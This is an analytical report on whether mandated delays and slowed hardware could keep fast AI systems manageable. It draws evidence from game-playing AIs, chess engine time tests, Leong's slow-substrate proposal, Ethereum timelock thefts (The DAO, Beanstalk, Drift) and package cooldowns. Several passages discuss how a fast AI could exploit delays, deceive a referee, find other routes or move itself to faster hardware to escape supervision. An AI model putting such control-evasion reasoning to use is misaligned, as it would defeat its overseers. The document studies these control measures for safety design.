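*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony program that drives in the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. Its normal latency was 23 to 30 milliseconds. The researchers retrained it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds for solo time trials at Lago Maggiore, and all three versions set superhuman lap times.

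Of the three tracks in the study, Maggiore was where people came closest to matching the program's lap time. In July 2021, Sophy lapped it in 114.249 seconds without a delay, and Valerio Gallo, a champion player, took 114.466. The gap was only 0.217 seconds, so a delay that slowed Sophy by even half a second a lap would have put it behind him.

An empty track is very predictable because its layout is fixed. Sophy received the positions of the track's edges for roughly the next six seconds of driving, which is 333 metres at 200 kilometres an hour. The car travels 14 of those metres during a delay of 250 milliseconds. The program had also practised for more than 45,000 hours, so it had little left to learn about any bend.

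Other cars are less predictable than bends. The researchers note that a human driver may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and that a version trained only against copies of itself would be ill-prepared for this. They therefore trained Sophy against a mix of opponents, including slower ones.

The researchers did not test the delay in races against people. Without a delay, a team of four Sophys lost 86–70 to four of the world's best players in July 2021, then won the October rematch 104–52 after the researchers had improved the program. When a referee asked how a delay of 250 milliseconds would affect Sophy, the researchers replied in the *Peer Review File* that reaction time matters less in racing than in "twitch games", which depend on reflexes. That seems plausible, but solo laps don't include the sudden moves by other drivers for which reaction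 time matters most.

### AlphaStar and the limit on actions

All these delays limited how soon a program could respond, but not how many actions it could take. The Melee agents that played Professor Pro could take up to 1,800 actions a minute, while even top professionals in StarCraft, a game known for rapid input, rarely exceed 400. DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, is an example of why the number of actions matters.

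In StarCraft II, players manage an economy while commanding sometimes hundreds of units across a large map. In January 2019 AlphaStar won ten games out of eleven against two professionals, TLO and MaNa. It was not especially quick to react. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* quotes DeepMind as giving an average delay of 350 milliseconds between observation and action. AlphaStar also took fewer actions on average than either player. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, it took 280 actions a minute, while MaNa took 390 and TLO 678. DeepMind later explained that TLO's figure was high partly because he used rapid-fire hotkeys.

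Critics objected to AlphaStar's bursts of activity, which did not show up in its average action rate. DeepMind had capped it at 300 actions in any full minute but allowed a rate of 600 a minute over five seconds, so it could give 50 precise orders in the few seconds that decide a battle. It could also zoom out to see more of the map than its opponents, so it lost less time moving its view between fights.

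Suppose three fights break out at once in different parts of the map, and each needs 15 orders within five seconds. AlphaStar starts about a third of a second late but can still give all 45. At his average rate, MaNa could give about 32, and he would use some of those to move his view between fights. The program's advantage is that it can command all three groups of units almost at once. Doubling its delay would make it start another third of a second later, whereas a cap of 22 orders in five seconds would block 23 of the 45.

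The version DeepMind presented later in 2019 had roughly that cap. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes delays from network latency and computation, as well as a limit on actions, which The Bitcoin Street Journal gives as 22 every five seconds. This version also had to view the game through a camera, as people do (DeepMind, 2019).

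| | January 2019 | Later in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 350 ms on average | Network and computing delays |
| Most actions in 5 seconds | 50 | 22 |
| Most actions in a minute | 300 | About 264 |
| View of the map | Zoomed out, except in the last game | Through a camera |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Ranked players online |
| Result | 10 wins, 1 loss | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |

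If both caps count actions the same way, the second cap reduced bursts by more than half but allowed almost the same rate over a full minute. The later version still reached Grandmaster, the highest league, though it was not the best player in the world. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* puts it in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in its region, so more than 100 people could have ranked above it.

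The view, the training and the opponents changed along with the cap, so this doesn't prove that the bursts won the January matches. AlphaStar's one loss in January came in the only game where it could not zoom out, but a single game is weak evidence. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* finds it mostly correct that superior speed and accuracy won the January matches. It adds that actions per minute are a poor measure of this because they don't measure how precise each action is or whether it matters in a fight.

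A former semi-professional player, commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, calls the argument about action rates misguided because skill at StarCraft consists of working out the right actions very quickly. On that view, limiting a program's speed removes part of the skill that the match is supposed to measure. That is a fair point about who deserved to win, but for someone deciding what to restrict, it matters more that a 350-millisecond delay still allowed the bursts, whereas a cap on actions prevented them.

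Vinyals and colleagues also tried different caps on how often AlphaStar could act, using a simplified version of their training. Tighter caps made it significantly weaker. Looser caps also made it weaker, possibly because it spent its training perfecting its control of individual units instead of exploring strategies.

### What a game leaves out

Each of these programs had practised the contest on an enormous scale, under the same rules it would compete under. An attacker on a real system can prepare this way only with a good enough copy of that system to practise on. Without one, it would probably predict the system less well than Sophy predicted a familiar corner. The attacker would also face defenders who can change the rules during the contest, for example by closing an account or extending a wait.

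Games restrict the attacker as well. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, but the game's designers had allowed for all of them. It couldn't open a second account, deceive the referee or attack the computer running the match. Outside a game, a party delayed on one route can look for another.

None of the games had a review window either, so nobody could inspect and cancel an action in the Melee agent's queue. The experiments therefore test only how a delay changes the contest between two players. The delays also lasted a fraction of a second. A delay of hours would give unexpected events more time to disrupt a plan, but it would give a fast AI far more time to think.

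Repeated play could favour either the human or the AI. AlphaStar's online opponents did not know who they were playing, so they had little chance to study its habits. The Capture the Flag testers studied their opponents' habits and succeeded, but those agents had stopped learning. An AI that kept learning might have changed its routes before the six hours were up.

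## Chess clocks, prepared moves and computing time

Chess players take turns and make one move at a time, so nobody can act in several places at once, and quick reactions hardly matter unless a player is about to run out of time. A faster thinker's remaining advantage is working out more of the game before each move. A clock measures how long players think and a rating scale measures how well they play, so researchers can use chess to quantify the value of the planning time that a mandated delay gives both sides.

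Most of the evidence comes from enthusiasts who run matches between chess programs, known as engines, and publish the scores. Few of these tests have been peer reviewed, but anyone with a computer can repeat them.

### What a rating lead is worth

On the Elo scale, a decent club player has a rating of about 1500 and a grandmaster usually has more than 2500. According to *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The general formula is:

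**E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d / 400))**

Here d is a player's lead in points and E is the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as its opponent has about ten extra doublings of thinking time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If each doubling adds 50 Elo points and the two are otherwise equally good, the AI leads by 500 points and scores about 95%. The 50 points is an assumption, and in engine tests the gain from a doubling depends heavily on how much time the players already have.

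### Each doubling adds less

*Experiments*, a web page of computer-chess tests, reports matches between two copies of Stockfish 9, one of the strongest engines of 2018. One copy had two or eight times as much time as the other.

| Slower copy's time for 40 moves | Lead with twice the time | Draws with twice the time | Lead with eight times the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 109 | 55% | 253 |
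| 30 seconds | 94 | 59% | 215 |
| 1 minute | 83 | 61% | 173 |
| 2 minutes | 66 | 63% | 152 |
| 5 minutes | 46 | 65% | not tested |
| 10 minutes | 52 | 61% | not tested |
| 20 minutes | 45 | 67% | not tested |

The last two rows come from only 100 games each, with a margin of error of about 40 points either way, so the small rise at ten minutes isn't meaningful. The fall from 109 to 45 is too large to plausibly be chance.

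In each lower row of the table, both copies have more time, but the ratio between their times is the same. A longer mandated delay has the same effect on two planners. When the slower copy's time rose from 15 seconds to 2 minutes, the score of the copy with eight times as long fell from 82% to about 71%.

Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's own measurements, has similar results. In games of about a minute per player, Stockfish gained 218 points from having eight times as much time, or 73 per doubling. In ten-second games, two of the results together imply about 130 per doubling. In the one-minute tests, eight processors working together gained 179 points over one, most of the benefit of giving a single processor eight times as long.

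In Stockfish's measurements from five-second games, a 20% difference in time made a difference of 38 Elo points for version 7 and 25 for version 15. The gain has shrunk but is not negligible, so Blass's claim in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that top engines now gain almost nothing from a doubling of time is too strong for fast games. A reply in the same discussion explains why the gain has to shrink. The longer an engine has already searched, the less often more time changes its choice of move, and an engine that plays almost perfectly has little left to gain.

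The thousandfold advantage is about ten doublings, so the measured gains per doubling can be used to estimate its effect. Starting from 15 seconds for 40 moves, the seven doublings in the table add up to 495 points. Three more at 45 points each would bring the total to 630, for an expected score of 97%. This is probably too high, because adding up single doublings overstates a long lead. The first three add up to 286 points, but the direct match at eight times the time gave 253. Starting from 20 minutes, ten doublings at 45 points each would give 450 points and an expected score of 93%. If the gain kept shrinking and averaged 20 points per doubling, the AI would lead by 200 points, for an expected score of 76%.

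### Why draws matter

More time narrows the gap partly because chess allows draws. Drost notes in *NNUE at LTC* that Stockfish 11 led another engine, Ethereal, by 253 points in one-minute games but by only 170 in one-hour games. He thinks this is because Ethereal is less likely to blunder away a drawn position when it has an hour, not because it makes better use of long thinking times.

Stockfish's data supports him. From ordinary openings, version 17 led version 14 by 108 points in ten-second games and by 72 in one-minute games. From openings that give one side a clear advantage, which makes draws less common, the lead was nearly the same at both speeds, at 165 and 164 points. These matches compare better software with worse rather than more thinking time with less, but they suggest that the narrowing depends on the weaker side being able to draw.

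Outside chess, a bank clerk who can refuse any doubtful transfer has something like a draw available, and an extra hour helps the clerk find it. A programmer who has to find every flaw in a system before an attacker finds one has no such safe result, so the chess figures give much less reason to expect extra time to help the programmer catch up.

### People against engines

People gain more from extra time than engines do. On Lichess, a free chess website, tournament players can give up half their time before a game. *Fair time handicaps* estimates the effect from tens of thousands of these games. Halving a five-minute allowance lowers a player's strength by 155 points, halving three minutes lowers it by 168, and halving one minute lowers it by 293. The engine Stockfish 9 gained 66 points when its time for 40 moves doubled from two minutes to four.

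The author turned these figures into handicaps and tried them in a tournament with four friends. A player rated 2217 got about one minute and a player rated 1969 got four, with two extra seconds per move for both. The higher-rated players scored 10½ out of 20, close to the even result the handicaps were meant to produce, though 20 games are too few to prove much.

Against modern engines, people need a bigger handicap than time. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a free engine that plays people on Lichess after giving up one or more of its pieces. The project's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* covers games in which Leela started without a knight. With a minute each and a second more per move, Leela won 178 games, drew two and lost none. It performed at a rating of about 2700 in games of three to five minutes and about 2630 in longer ones, where the extra time helped the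 people more than it helped Leela.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. In three-minute games, one extra second per move lowered Leela's performance by more than 100 points. People needed over 70 moves on average to beat it, so the extra seconds added up to more than a minute. Some of the players' improvement may have come from practice, since most of the slower games came later. Only one player, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead at the slower speed, by 20 points to 14.

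Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 tournament in which human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela started without a rook and played at the speed of a fast game. Leela's performance rating was 2321, compared with 2909 in earlier games against some of the world's best players at three minutes plus two seconds per move.

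The people in Jerusalem had about 25 times as long, or between four and five doublings, so the difference of 588 points comes to roughly 125 per doubling. But the opponents differed: many of those in Jerusalem were young and probably better than their ratings, and Leela did better against the titled players there, at 2417. Leela also did not use the extra time, so the result shows how much people gain when only they use it, whereas a uniform delay would let the engine compute for longer too.

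Even with hours to think, a strong grandmaster would lose to an engine if both sides started with all their pieces. From the Jerusalem results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a grandmaster rated about 2600 would be evenly matched with its engine in slow games if the engine started without a knight.

### Moves prepared in advance

Both players can also prepare moves before the game. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, gives an example in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Before a 2017 game against the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov, he found a new twelfth move in a known opening. The move appeared to lose a piece, and it became clear only several moves later that it was winning. When the position came up, Edwards already had his reply, while Lobanov had to work out what was wrong with his own position.

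Endgame tables store the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces on the board. An engine with these tables can look up the result instead of calculating it. The tables help less as engines get better at calculating. In Stockfish's tests, six-piece tables added 16.5 points to version 9 and only 2.7 to version 15.

Leela's neural network also stores planning done in training, long before the game, though in a less explicit form. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* limited Leela to one position per move, without considering any reply by the opponent. It still played at a rating above 2200, which is good enough to trouble a master.

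A delay before moves take effect does not slow down preparation or calculation, because the player or engine has the answer before the wait begins. It may even favour a player who submits early. Chess websites let players enter a move, called a pre-move, before the opponent has replied. Suppose every move takes effect an hour after a player enters it, and the opponent's reply appears 40 minutes after a pre-move. The pre-move takes effect 20 minutes later, while a player who waited to see the reply would need the full hour. The opponent may do something unexpected, so pre-moves suit positions where the reply is easy to predict.

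### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them consult engines. In the 32nd world championship final, which ran from June 2020 to October 2022, each player had 50 days for every ten moves. *32nd ICCF WC Statistics* counts 119 draws in 136 games. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and 116 of the 120 games he didn't play in were draws. Edwards won the championship with two wins and 14 draws, and he says one of the wins came from a clerical error.

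Draws have become even more common since then. *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), a forum discussion, reports that the first 55 games to finish in the next final were all draws. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, says that around 98% of games in many tournaments are draws. He helped organize a trial of a new scoring system that gives more credit for a draw to the player with more material left. *ICCF tries to value draws* mentions another experiment, in which games start from preset openings instead of the usual position.

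The long wait caused this only in combination with stronger engines. Correspondence players already had days per move in 1996, when Edwards won an event with nine more wins than losses, but the engines the public could buy were too weak to make much difference. Now a person who would lose to Stockfish in any ordinary game can use the days between moves to run Stockfish and hold it to a draw.

So a delay can help a slow party a lot if it leaves time to consult something fast. A chess player can download a free engine that is about as good as anything the opponent can use, and can trust its advice because it has no stake in the result. A defender with a noticeably worse assistant would be worse off. To match Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long in ten-second games and, by the project's estimate, 16 times as long in one-minute games. The ratio grew in longer games because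 each further doubling of thinking time improved the weaker engine's play less.

How much the person still contributes is uncertain. Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, denies that the best computers simply won his championship, and says that engines fall short at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. His own example suggests that a person's advantage in such planning may now make little difference. Against Sergey Osipov, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make one black pawn advance. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed Osipov to claim a draw. Edwards tried something else, but the game was still drawn.

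### Slowing the AI instead of its actions

A mandated delay gives a fast AI more time to plan, while slowing the AI itself reduces that time. In the earlier one-hour example, hardware 1,000 times slower would cut the AI's thinking time during the delay from 1,000 hours to one. This is difficult to arrange because somebody has to control the hardware.

Lester Leong proposes this kind of slowing in *Slowed ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He borrows Bostrom's distinction between thinking better, thinking faster and having many minds work together, and treats total intelligence as the product of the three:

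**Total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents**

If that is right, developers could build a system that thinks very well and keep it manageable by making it slow. Leong imagines a plant that produces a theory as good as Einstein's relativity but takes 30 to 40 years, where Einstein took about ten. People would have plenty of time to check each step.

Leong suggests slowing the system by running it on computers made from DNA, enzymes or other chemical reactions, which have a natural speed limit. He prefers these to a slowed-down ordinary processor, because somebody could speed that up again. Developers might train the system on fast hardware and then move it to the slow kind. He says people could watch a slow superintelligence and step in, whereas one locked in a box could still outthink its guards.

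Chess results suggest that an engine would have to be slowed drastically to bring it level with a person. In the tests that limited the number of positions searched, Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 100,000 per move to beat an engine about as strong as a top human player. At a million positions a second, that takes a tenth of a second. A person with two hours for 40 tournament moves has three minutes per move, so Stockfish would have to run about 1,800 times slower. Leela's result from a single position also shows that slowing an engine doesn't remove the skill it gained in training, provided it has time to finish that short calculation.

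Leong's *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* describes a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now very outdated language model, played StarCraft II through text descriptions against the game's easiest built-in opponent. The model normally took about six seconds to respond, and Leong added waits while the game continued. The model did no thinking during those waits, so they simulate a slower thinker rather than a mandated delay with time to plan.

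The model won all ten games with no added wait and again with six extra seconds. It won nine with 12 extra seconds, seven with 18, two with 25 and none with 31. Each response queued orders that the game kept carrying out between responses, which probably explains why short waits did little harm. With longer waits, the model's assessments still looked sensible to Leong, but its army and buildings were gone before it could respond to an attack.

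One commenter on the experiment objects that the model had never practised playing slowly. A player trained at that speed would build automatic defences and concentrate on long-term strategy, much as game-playing agents trained with a delay learn to compensate for it. Testing an unprepared model would therefore make slow AI look less capable, and so safer, than it is. Results from Leela Chess Zero offer some support for this objection. Starting without both knights should be a slightly bigger handicap than giving up a queen for a knight, but the project reports almost equally good results, which it credits to a network trained for that kind of game.

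Leong replies that models that reason at length before answering might notice that they are too slow and change their strategy without any training. He thinks they would also be the most vulnerable to slowing, because more of their ability comes from that reasoning. Both could be true, but a model that adapts well would lose less from being slow, which weakens the case for relying on slowness.

Leong also accepts that slow hardware alone would not control a superintelligence, since given enough time it would find a way to move to something faster. But he thinks slowing it might let weaker but faster minds supervise it for a limited period. Whether they could is an open question, and he mentions the common objection that chimpanzees would not discover relativity even in a million years. His StarCraft experiment doesn't address the question because it involved no supervision. In *Slowed ASI*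 he had suggested a more direct test, in which a weaker model running at high speed tries to check the work of a stronger one running slowly.

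## Waiting periods on Ethereum: The DAO in 2016 and Beanstalk in 2022

On Ethereum, a delay can give other people time to stop a theft or undo it. The thieves who attacked The DAO in 2016 and Beanstalk in 2022 both had to wait. The DAO's investors got their money back, while Beanstalk's users lost about $77 million. Much of the difference comes from when the wait came in each attack.

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger of balances and payments that thousands of computers keep in agreement. It also runs smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules without anybody's approval. Some smart contracts use on-chain voting, in which users propose changes to the rules and vote on them, usually with more votes for those who have put in more money. The contract then carries out whatever passes. A timelock delays an approved change for a set time. With a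 two-day timelock, users have two days to read the change, object to it or take their money out.

### The DAO

The DAO, short for decentralized autonomous organization, was a smart contract that raised money from the public in 2016 and let the investors decide together how to use it. That May, Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer science professor at Cornell, and two colleagues published a warning about its flaws. In *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, Sirer (2026) recalls that nearly $200 million was at risk and that an attack came three weeks after the warning.

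He compares the flaw to a cash machine that hands over the money before deducting it from the account, so a customer can keep withdrawing the same balance. On 17 June an attacker exploited the flaw repeatedly and took more than 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, according to *Ethereum Block 1,920,000*, a page on Blockchain.com. Sirer values the stolen ether at roughly $60 million. It was about 5% of all ether in existence, and another 10% was still at risk.

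The attacker could move the ether out of The DAO but could not yet spend it. Anyone leaving The DAO had to put their share into a new contract, called a child DAO, and go through several waiting periods and votes before taking it out. On the day of the attack, Ethereum's creator, Buterin (2016), told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the thief could not withdraw anything for about another 27 days, the time left for setting up the child DAO. The slow exit held up the thief, though Sirer had earlier seen it as a warning sign because he feared it would distort how people voted.

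Ethereum had no authority that could return the money. Buterin's post proposed a soft fork, a change to the software run by miners, whose computers added new transactions to the ledger. Miners would then reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. This would freeze the stolen money without reversing any transactions, and leave time to discuss whether to give it back.

A week after the attack, Szilágyi wrote in *DAO Wars* (2016) that agreeing on something this big took much more argument than people had expected. The soft fork was due to start on 30 June, but two days before that, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum Soft Fork DoS Vector* (2016) described a flaw in it that exposed the network to denial of service, an attack that overloads computers until they can't do their normal work. The community had used 11 days and needed another plan.

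Meanwhile, The DAO was still losing money. The 27-day wait applied to taking ether out of a child DAO, not to draining The DAO itself, so anyone who knew the method could still take the rest. A group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the remaining ether, originally worth about $100 million, into a contract of their own. According to Hacking Distributed, the thief also followed investors who were leaving The DAO and gained the ability to attack their new contracts. Speed mattered as much in this part of the contest as it would have without a delay.

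The second plan was a hard fork, which would change the ledger itself. Wilcke (2016) described it on 15 July in *To fork or not to fork*. At block 1,920,000 (a block is a batch of transactions), the new software would move all the ether held by The DAO and its children into a refund contract. Investors could then claim one ether for every 100 DAO tokens they held. Wilcke thought there was no right decision and that the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, should not decide alone.

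Ether holders therefore voted online on whether Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum, should adopt the fork by default. More than 85% of the votes were in favour, according to *Ethereum Block 1,920,000*. That figure leaves out everyone who didn't vote, many of whom may have missed the vote because it was decided within days. Wilcke explained the hurry by saying the change would soon become impractical.

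The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it had moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had rescued, and that roughly 85% of miners were working on the new version. Miners had a reason to join the majority whatever they thought of the fork, since coins from an abandoned ledger would be worth little. Investors had received about 4.5 million ether by the time Buterin wrote. CoinDesk's *DAO Stakeholders Begin Withdrawing Their Ethers* reported 1,188 withdrawals in the first six hours.

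By then, 33 days had passed since the attack, six more than the wait Buterin had announced. The fork was still in time because the thief could not start taking the money out until the 27 days ended, and further waiting periods and votes came after that. If the whole exit had taken two weeks, the community would have had time only for the flawed soft fork.

Some miners refused to switch, arguing that Ethereum had worked correctly and that only The DAO's code was at fault. They kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had the ether. Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence defends a blockchain "free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everybody who had owned ether before the split now owned coins on both ledgers. According to Sirer, Ethereum Classic is now worth far less than 1% as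 much as Ethereum. The market clearly preferred the fork, but Ethereum Classic's low price doesn't show that the miners were wrong to object, because a community that can reverse a theft by vote can also reverse an honest payment.

### Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a digital currency called Bean, which was meant to stay at one dollar. Users received votes for depositing Beans and certain other assets, and anybody with at least 0.1% of the votes could propose a change to the contract. Normally a proposal could take effect only after voting had closed, but through an emergency route, two-thirds of the votes could pass a proposal as soon as it was 24 hours old.

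In April 2022 an attacker deposited about 212,000 Beans, enough to make proposals, and on 16 April filed two. One would transfer the project's funds to the attacker. The other would send $250,000 worth of Beans to Ukraine's official cryptocurrency donation address, according to *Hack Analysis* by gmhacker.eth, a reviewer at the security company Immunefi.

At a town hall after the attack, Beanstalk's founders said these were the first proposals to appear without the development team's knowledge, which they had found odd. But one was plainly a donation to Ukraine, and they assumed the other was a duplicate, so they didn't think much more about it.

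A little over 24 hours after filing the proposals, the attacker took out flash loans of more than $1 billion. A flash loan must be repaid within the same transaction or the whole transaction is cancelled, so the lender needs no security. The attacker deposited the borrowed money, which gave them more than 78% of the votes, according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*. The same transaction passed the proposal, took Beanstalk's funds and repaid the loans. Ethereum carries out a transaction completely or not at all, so even a defender who could react instantly could not have stepped in halfway.

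*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022), the development team's statement, places the attack at about 12:24 UTC on 17 April and the theft at roughly $77 million in assets other than Beans. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) attributes the widely reported figure of $182 million to the analytics company PeckShield. The founders said at the town hall that the total value held in Beanstalk had included Beans, but their figure for the theft did not. Beans lost most of their value after the attack.

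Three hours later, the attacker had converted the stolen money to ether and moved it into Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds come from. The DAO's thief, by contrast, had been unable to spend anything for weeks. By 19 April, Beanstalk Farms was offering its attacker a reward for returning 90% of the money.

As soon as Beanstalk's founders learned of the attack, they used their powers as owners of the contract to pause it and switch off voting. If they had done so a day earlier, the proposal could not have passed. In Schwartau's terms, the protection lasted 24 hours and the response would have been quick, but detection came only after the theft. The wait also ran from the Saturday before Easter to Easter Sunday, whether or not the attacker chose that weekend on purpose.

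Even someone who read the dangerous proposal correctly during the wait might have underestimated it. It would hand over the project's money, but a stranger with a tiny share of the votes had filed it, so it would have looked certain to fail. The votes needed to pass it appeared only at the moment it took effect.

The attacker also had plenty of time to plan. The founders said the emergency route had been in Beanstalk's code and published design since the launch, about nine months earlier. On a public blockchain, an attacker can rehearse, as the game-playing programs did. For the Immunefi article, gmhacker.eth reproduced a simpler version of the theft on a private copy of Ethereum and simulated the one-day wait.

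### Where in the sequence a delay has to sit

A delay gives reviewers useful time only after the attacker has everything needed to do the harm:

**Useful wait = time of effect − time of the last step that confers power**

At Beanstalk, the last such step was getting the votes. The attacker filed the proposal on Saturday, then got the votes and carried out the proposal at the same time on Sunday, so the useful wait was zero. Extending the 24-hour delay to 30 days would have left the useful wait at zero, because the attacker could have filed a month in advance. Moving the 24-hour delay to after the vote would have made the useful wait one day.

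| | The DAO | Beanstalk |
|---|---|---|
| Required wait | About 27 days, then further steps | 24 hours |
| Last step that conferred power | Moving the ether into a child DAO | Borrowing two-thirds of the votes |
| When that step came | Before the wait | After the wait |
| What people could see during the wait | Millions of missing ether | Two odd proposals with little support |
| Useful wait | At least 27 days | None |
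| Outcome | Investors could reclaim their ether | About $77 million stolen |

A delay before the vote helps by giving people time to read the proposal, but they have to judge what might happen. During a delay after the vote, they know what will happen unless they act. The DAO's history suggests how much this difference matters. Sirer and his colleagues described its weaknesses three weeks before the theft, and The DAO kept running. After the theft, people organized two forks and a rescue in less than five weeks.

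These are only two cases, and they differ in more than the position of the wait. The DAO's thief had taken a large share of all the ether in existence, so every holder had an interest in the outcome. The $77 million stolen from Beanstalk was far too small to threaten Ethereum as a whole, so the community might not have rewritten the ledger even if the money had not moved for a month. But with a delay after the vote, Beanstalk would not have needed a fork, because the founders could have paused the contract themselves.

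Beanstalk's founders concluded that voting should be resistant to flash loans, while gmhacker.eth blames the lack of a delay between voting and execution. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* explains that the contract counted votes from the deposits it held at the moment of execution. If it had counted the deposits from before the proposal, a loan taken a day later would have been useless. Counting earlier deposits would not stop an attacker who bought votes slowly with their own money. A delay after the vote would help against both kinds of attacker, provided somebody noticed that an unpopular proposal had suddenly won.

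Designers may not know which step gives an attacker power. The DAO's designers did not intend its withdrawal code to let anybody take the same money many times, so they could not have deliberately placed a delay after that step. The delay worked because it was at the exit, which the thief had to use however they had obtained the money. Delaying money as it leaves a system is a sensible precaution against unknown flaws, but honest users have to wait too, and the delay only helps when people can still reverse the harm during the wait, which they cannot do once somebody has read a secret.

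Delays also slow down repairs. Projects keep emergency routes because a flaw may need fixing before a normal vote can finish, and Beanstalk's attacker used that route. Sirer expects AI systems to find flaws faster than people can fix them, which would make slow repairs more dangerous. One way to reduce the conflict is to exempt only actions that halt activity. In the wrong hands, the Beanstalk founders' power to pause the contract could have locked users out, but it could not have sent their money to a stranger, whereas the emergency vote could do anything that a normal vote could.

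### Drift and the timelock set to zero

A theft in 2026 shows what can happen without a wait after the last step. On 1 April attackers took about $285 million from Drift, which TRM Labs describes as the largest decentralized exchange for perpetual futures (bets on prices with no end date) on Solana, another blockchain. Drift said in a statement, quoted by Garcia (2026) in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, that the attackers had rapidly taken over the powers of its Security Council. The council's five members could change the exchange's rules by signing transactions together.

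The rapid takeover followed slower preparation. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* reports that the attackers posed as a trading firm, met people who worked on Drift at conferences in several countries and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to gain trust. According to QuillAudits, they probably tricked at least two council members into signing what looked like routine transactions between 23 and 30 March. The transactions handed over control of the exchange. A Solana feature called a durable nonce let the attackers keep the signed transactions and submit them whenever they liked.

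On 27 March Drift replaced four of the five council members. This could have ended the attack, but within three days the attackers had what they needed from two members of the new council. On 1 April they submitted two transactions one second apart and gained full control. They then removed the limits on withdrawals and used a worthless token as collateral to borrow real assets.

Hypernative (2026), a blockchain security company, says the new council's timelock was set to zero seconds. The takeover could therefore happen as soon as the signed transactions were submitted. TRM Labs lists timelocks on such administrative actions first among its lessons from the theft.

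To stop the attack, a timelock at Drift would have had to start when the attackers submitted the transactions. They had collected the signatures by 30 March, so a 24-hour wait counted from signing would have run out before 1 April, as Beanstalk's did before the vote. A 24-hour wait from submission would have kept the real council in charge for another day, with the pending transfer of control visible on the ledger. The council would have needed a way to cancel the transfer immediately. The wait would also have had to cover changes to the timelock, or the attackers could have set it back to zero as soon as they took over.

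Somebody would still have had to notice the transfer. OpenZeppelin's *Four Layers of DeFi Risk* lists changes to the timelock queue among the minimum that institutions should monitor. The attackers had disguised the transfer well enough to fool its signers, so they might have fooled a reviewer too. But they could choose which council members to deceive and when. Anybody with money on the exchange can inspect a transaction waiting in a public queue, and the attackers would have had to fool everyone who did.

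## Waiting before installing new software releases

A new software release is public as soon as it is published, like a transaction waiting in a timelock, but normally nothing makes anyone wait before running it. Most programs rely on code that their developers didn't write. Developers download this code as packages from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Packages usually depend on other packages, so a developer who asks for one may get dozens. A package manager works out which packages the program needs and downloads them.

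A cooldown is a setting that stops the package manager from installing any release younger than a chosen age. With a seven-day cooldown, someone installing a package on 10 June gets the newest version that was already public on 3 June. While people who use the setting wait, everyone else can install the release and researchers can inspect it.

### How a malicious release spreads within hours

*package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that people all over the world can install a new version seconds after its publisher runs one command on npm or PyPI. Often nobody chooses that version, because most packages accept any compatible newer version of the packages they depend on. Update bots such as GitHub's Dependabot also watch the registries and propose a code change when a new version appears. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*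 (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 56% of the update checks that projects had set up ran daily, and other automated tools accepted about 8% of Dependabot's proposals.

An attacker who takes over a publisher's account doesn't need to be fast, because the victims' own tools fetch the malicious release the next time they check for updates. In September 2025, an attacker tricked an npm publisher into revealing login details and released malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, these versions were live for roughly two hours before the community caught them and npm removed them. People download these packages more than two billion times a week in total, which averages about 24 million times in two hours, though many downloads during the attack would have been of older, safe versions.

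### Woodruff's ten attacks

In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff argued that developers should wait before installing new releases. He looked at how much time passed between the start of exploitation and its detection in ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025, including the one on chalk and debug. According to Nesbitt, it was less than a week in eight of the ten, so a seven-day cooldown would have avoided those eight. Woodruff himself estimated an 80–90% reduction in exposure (quoted in Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*).

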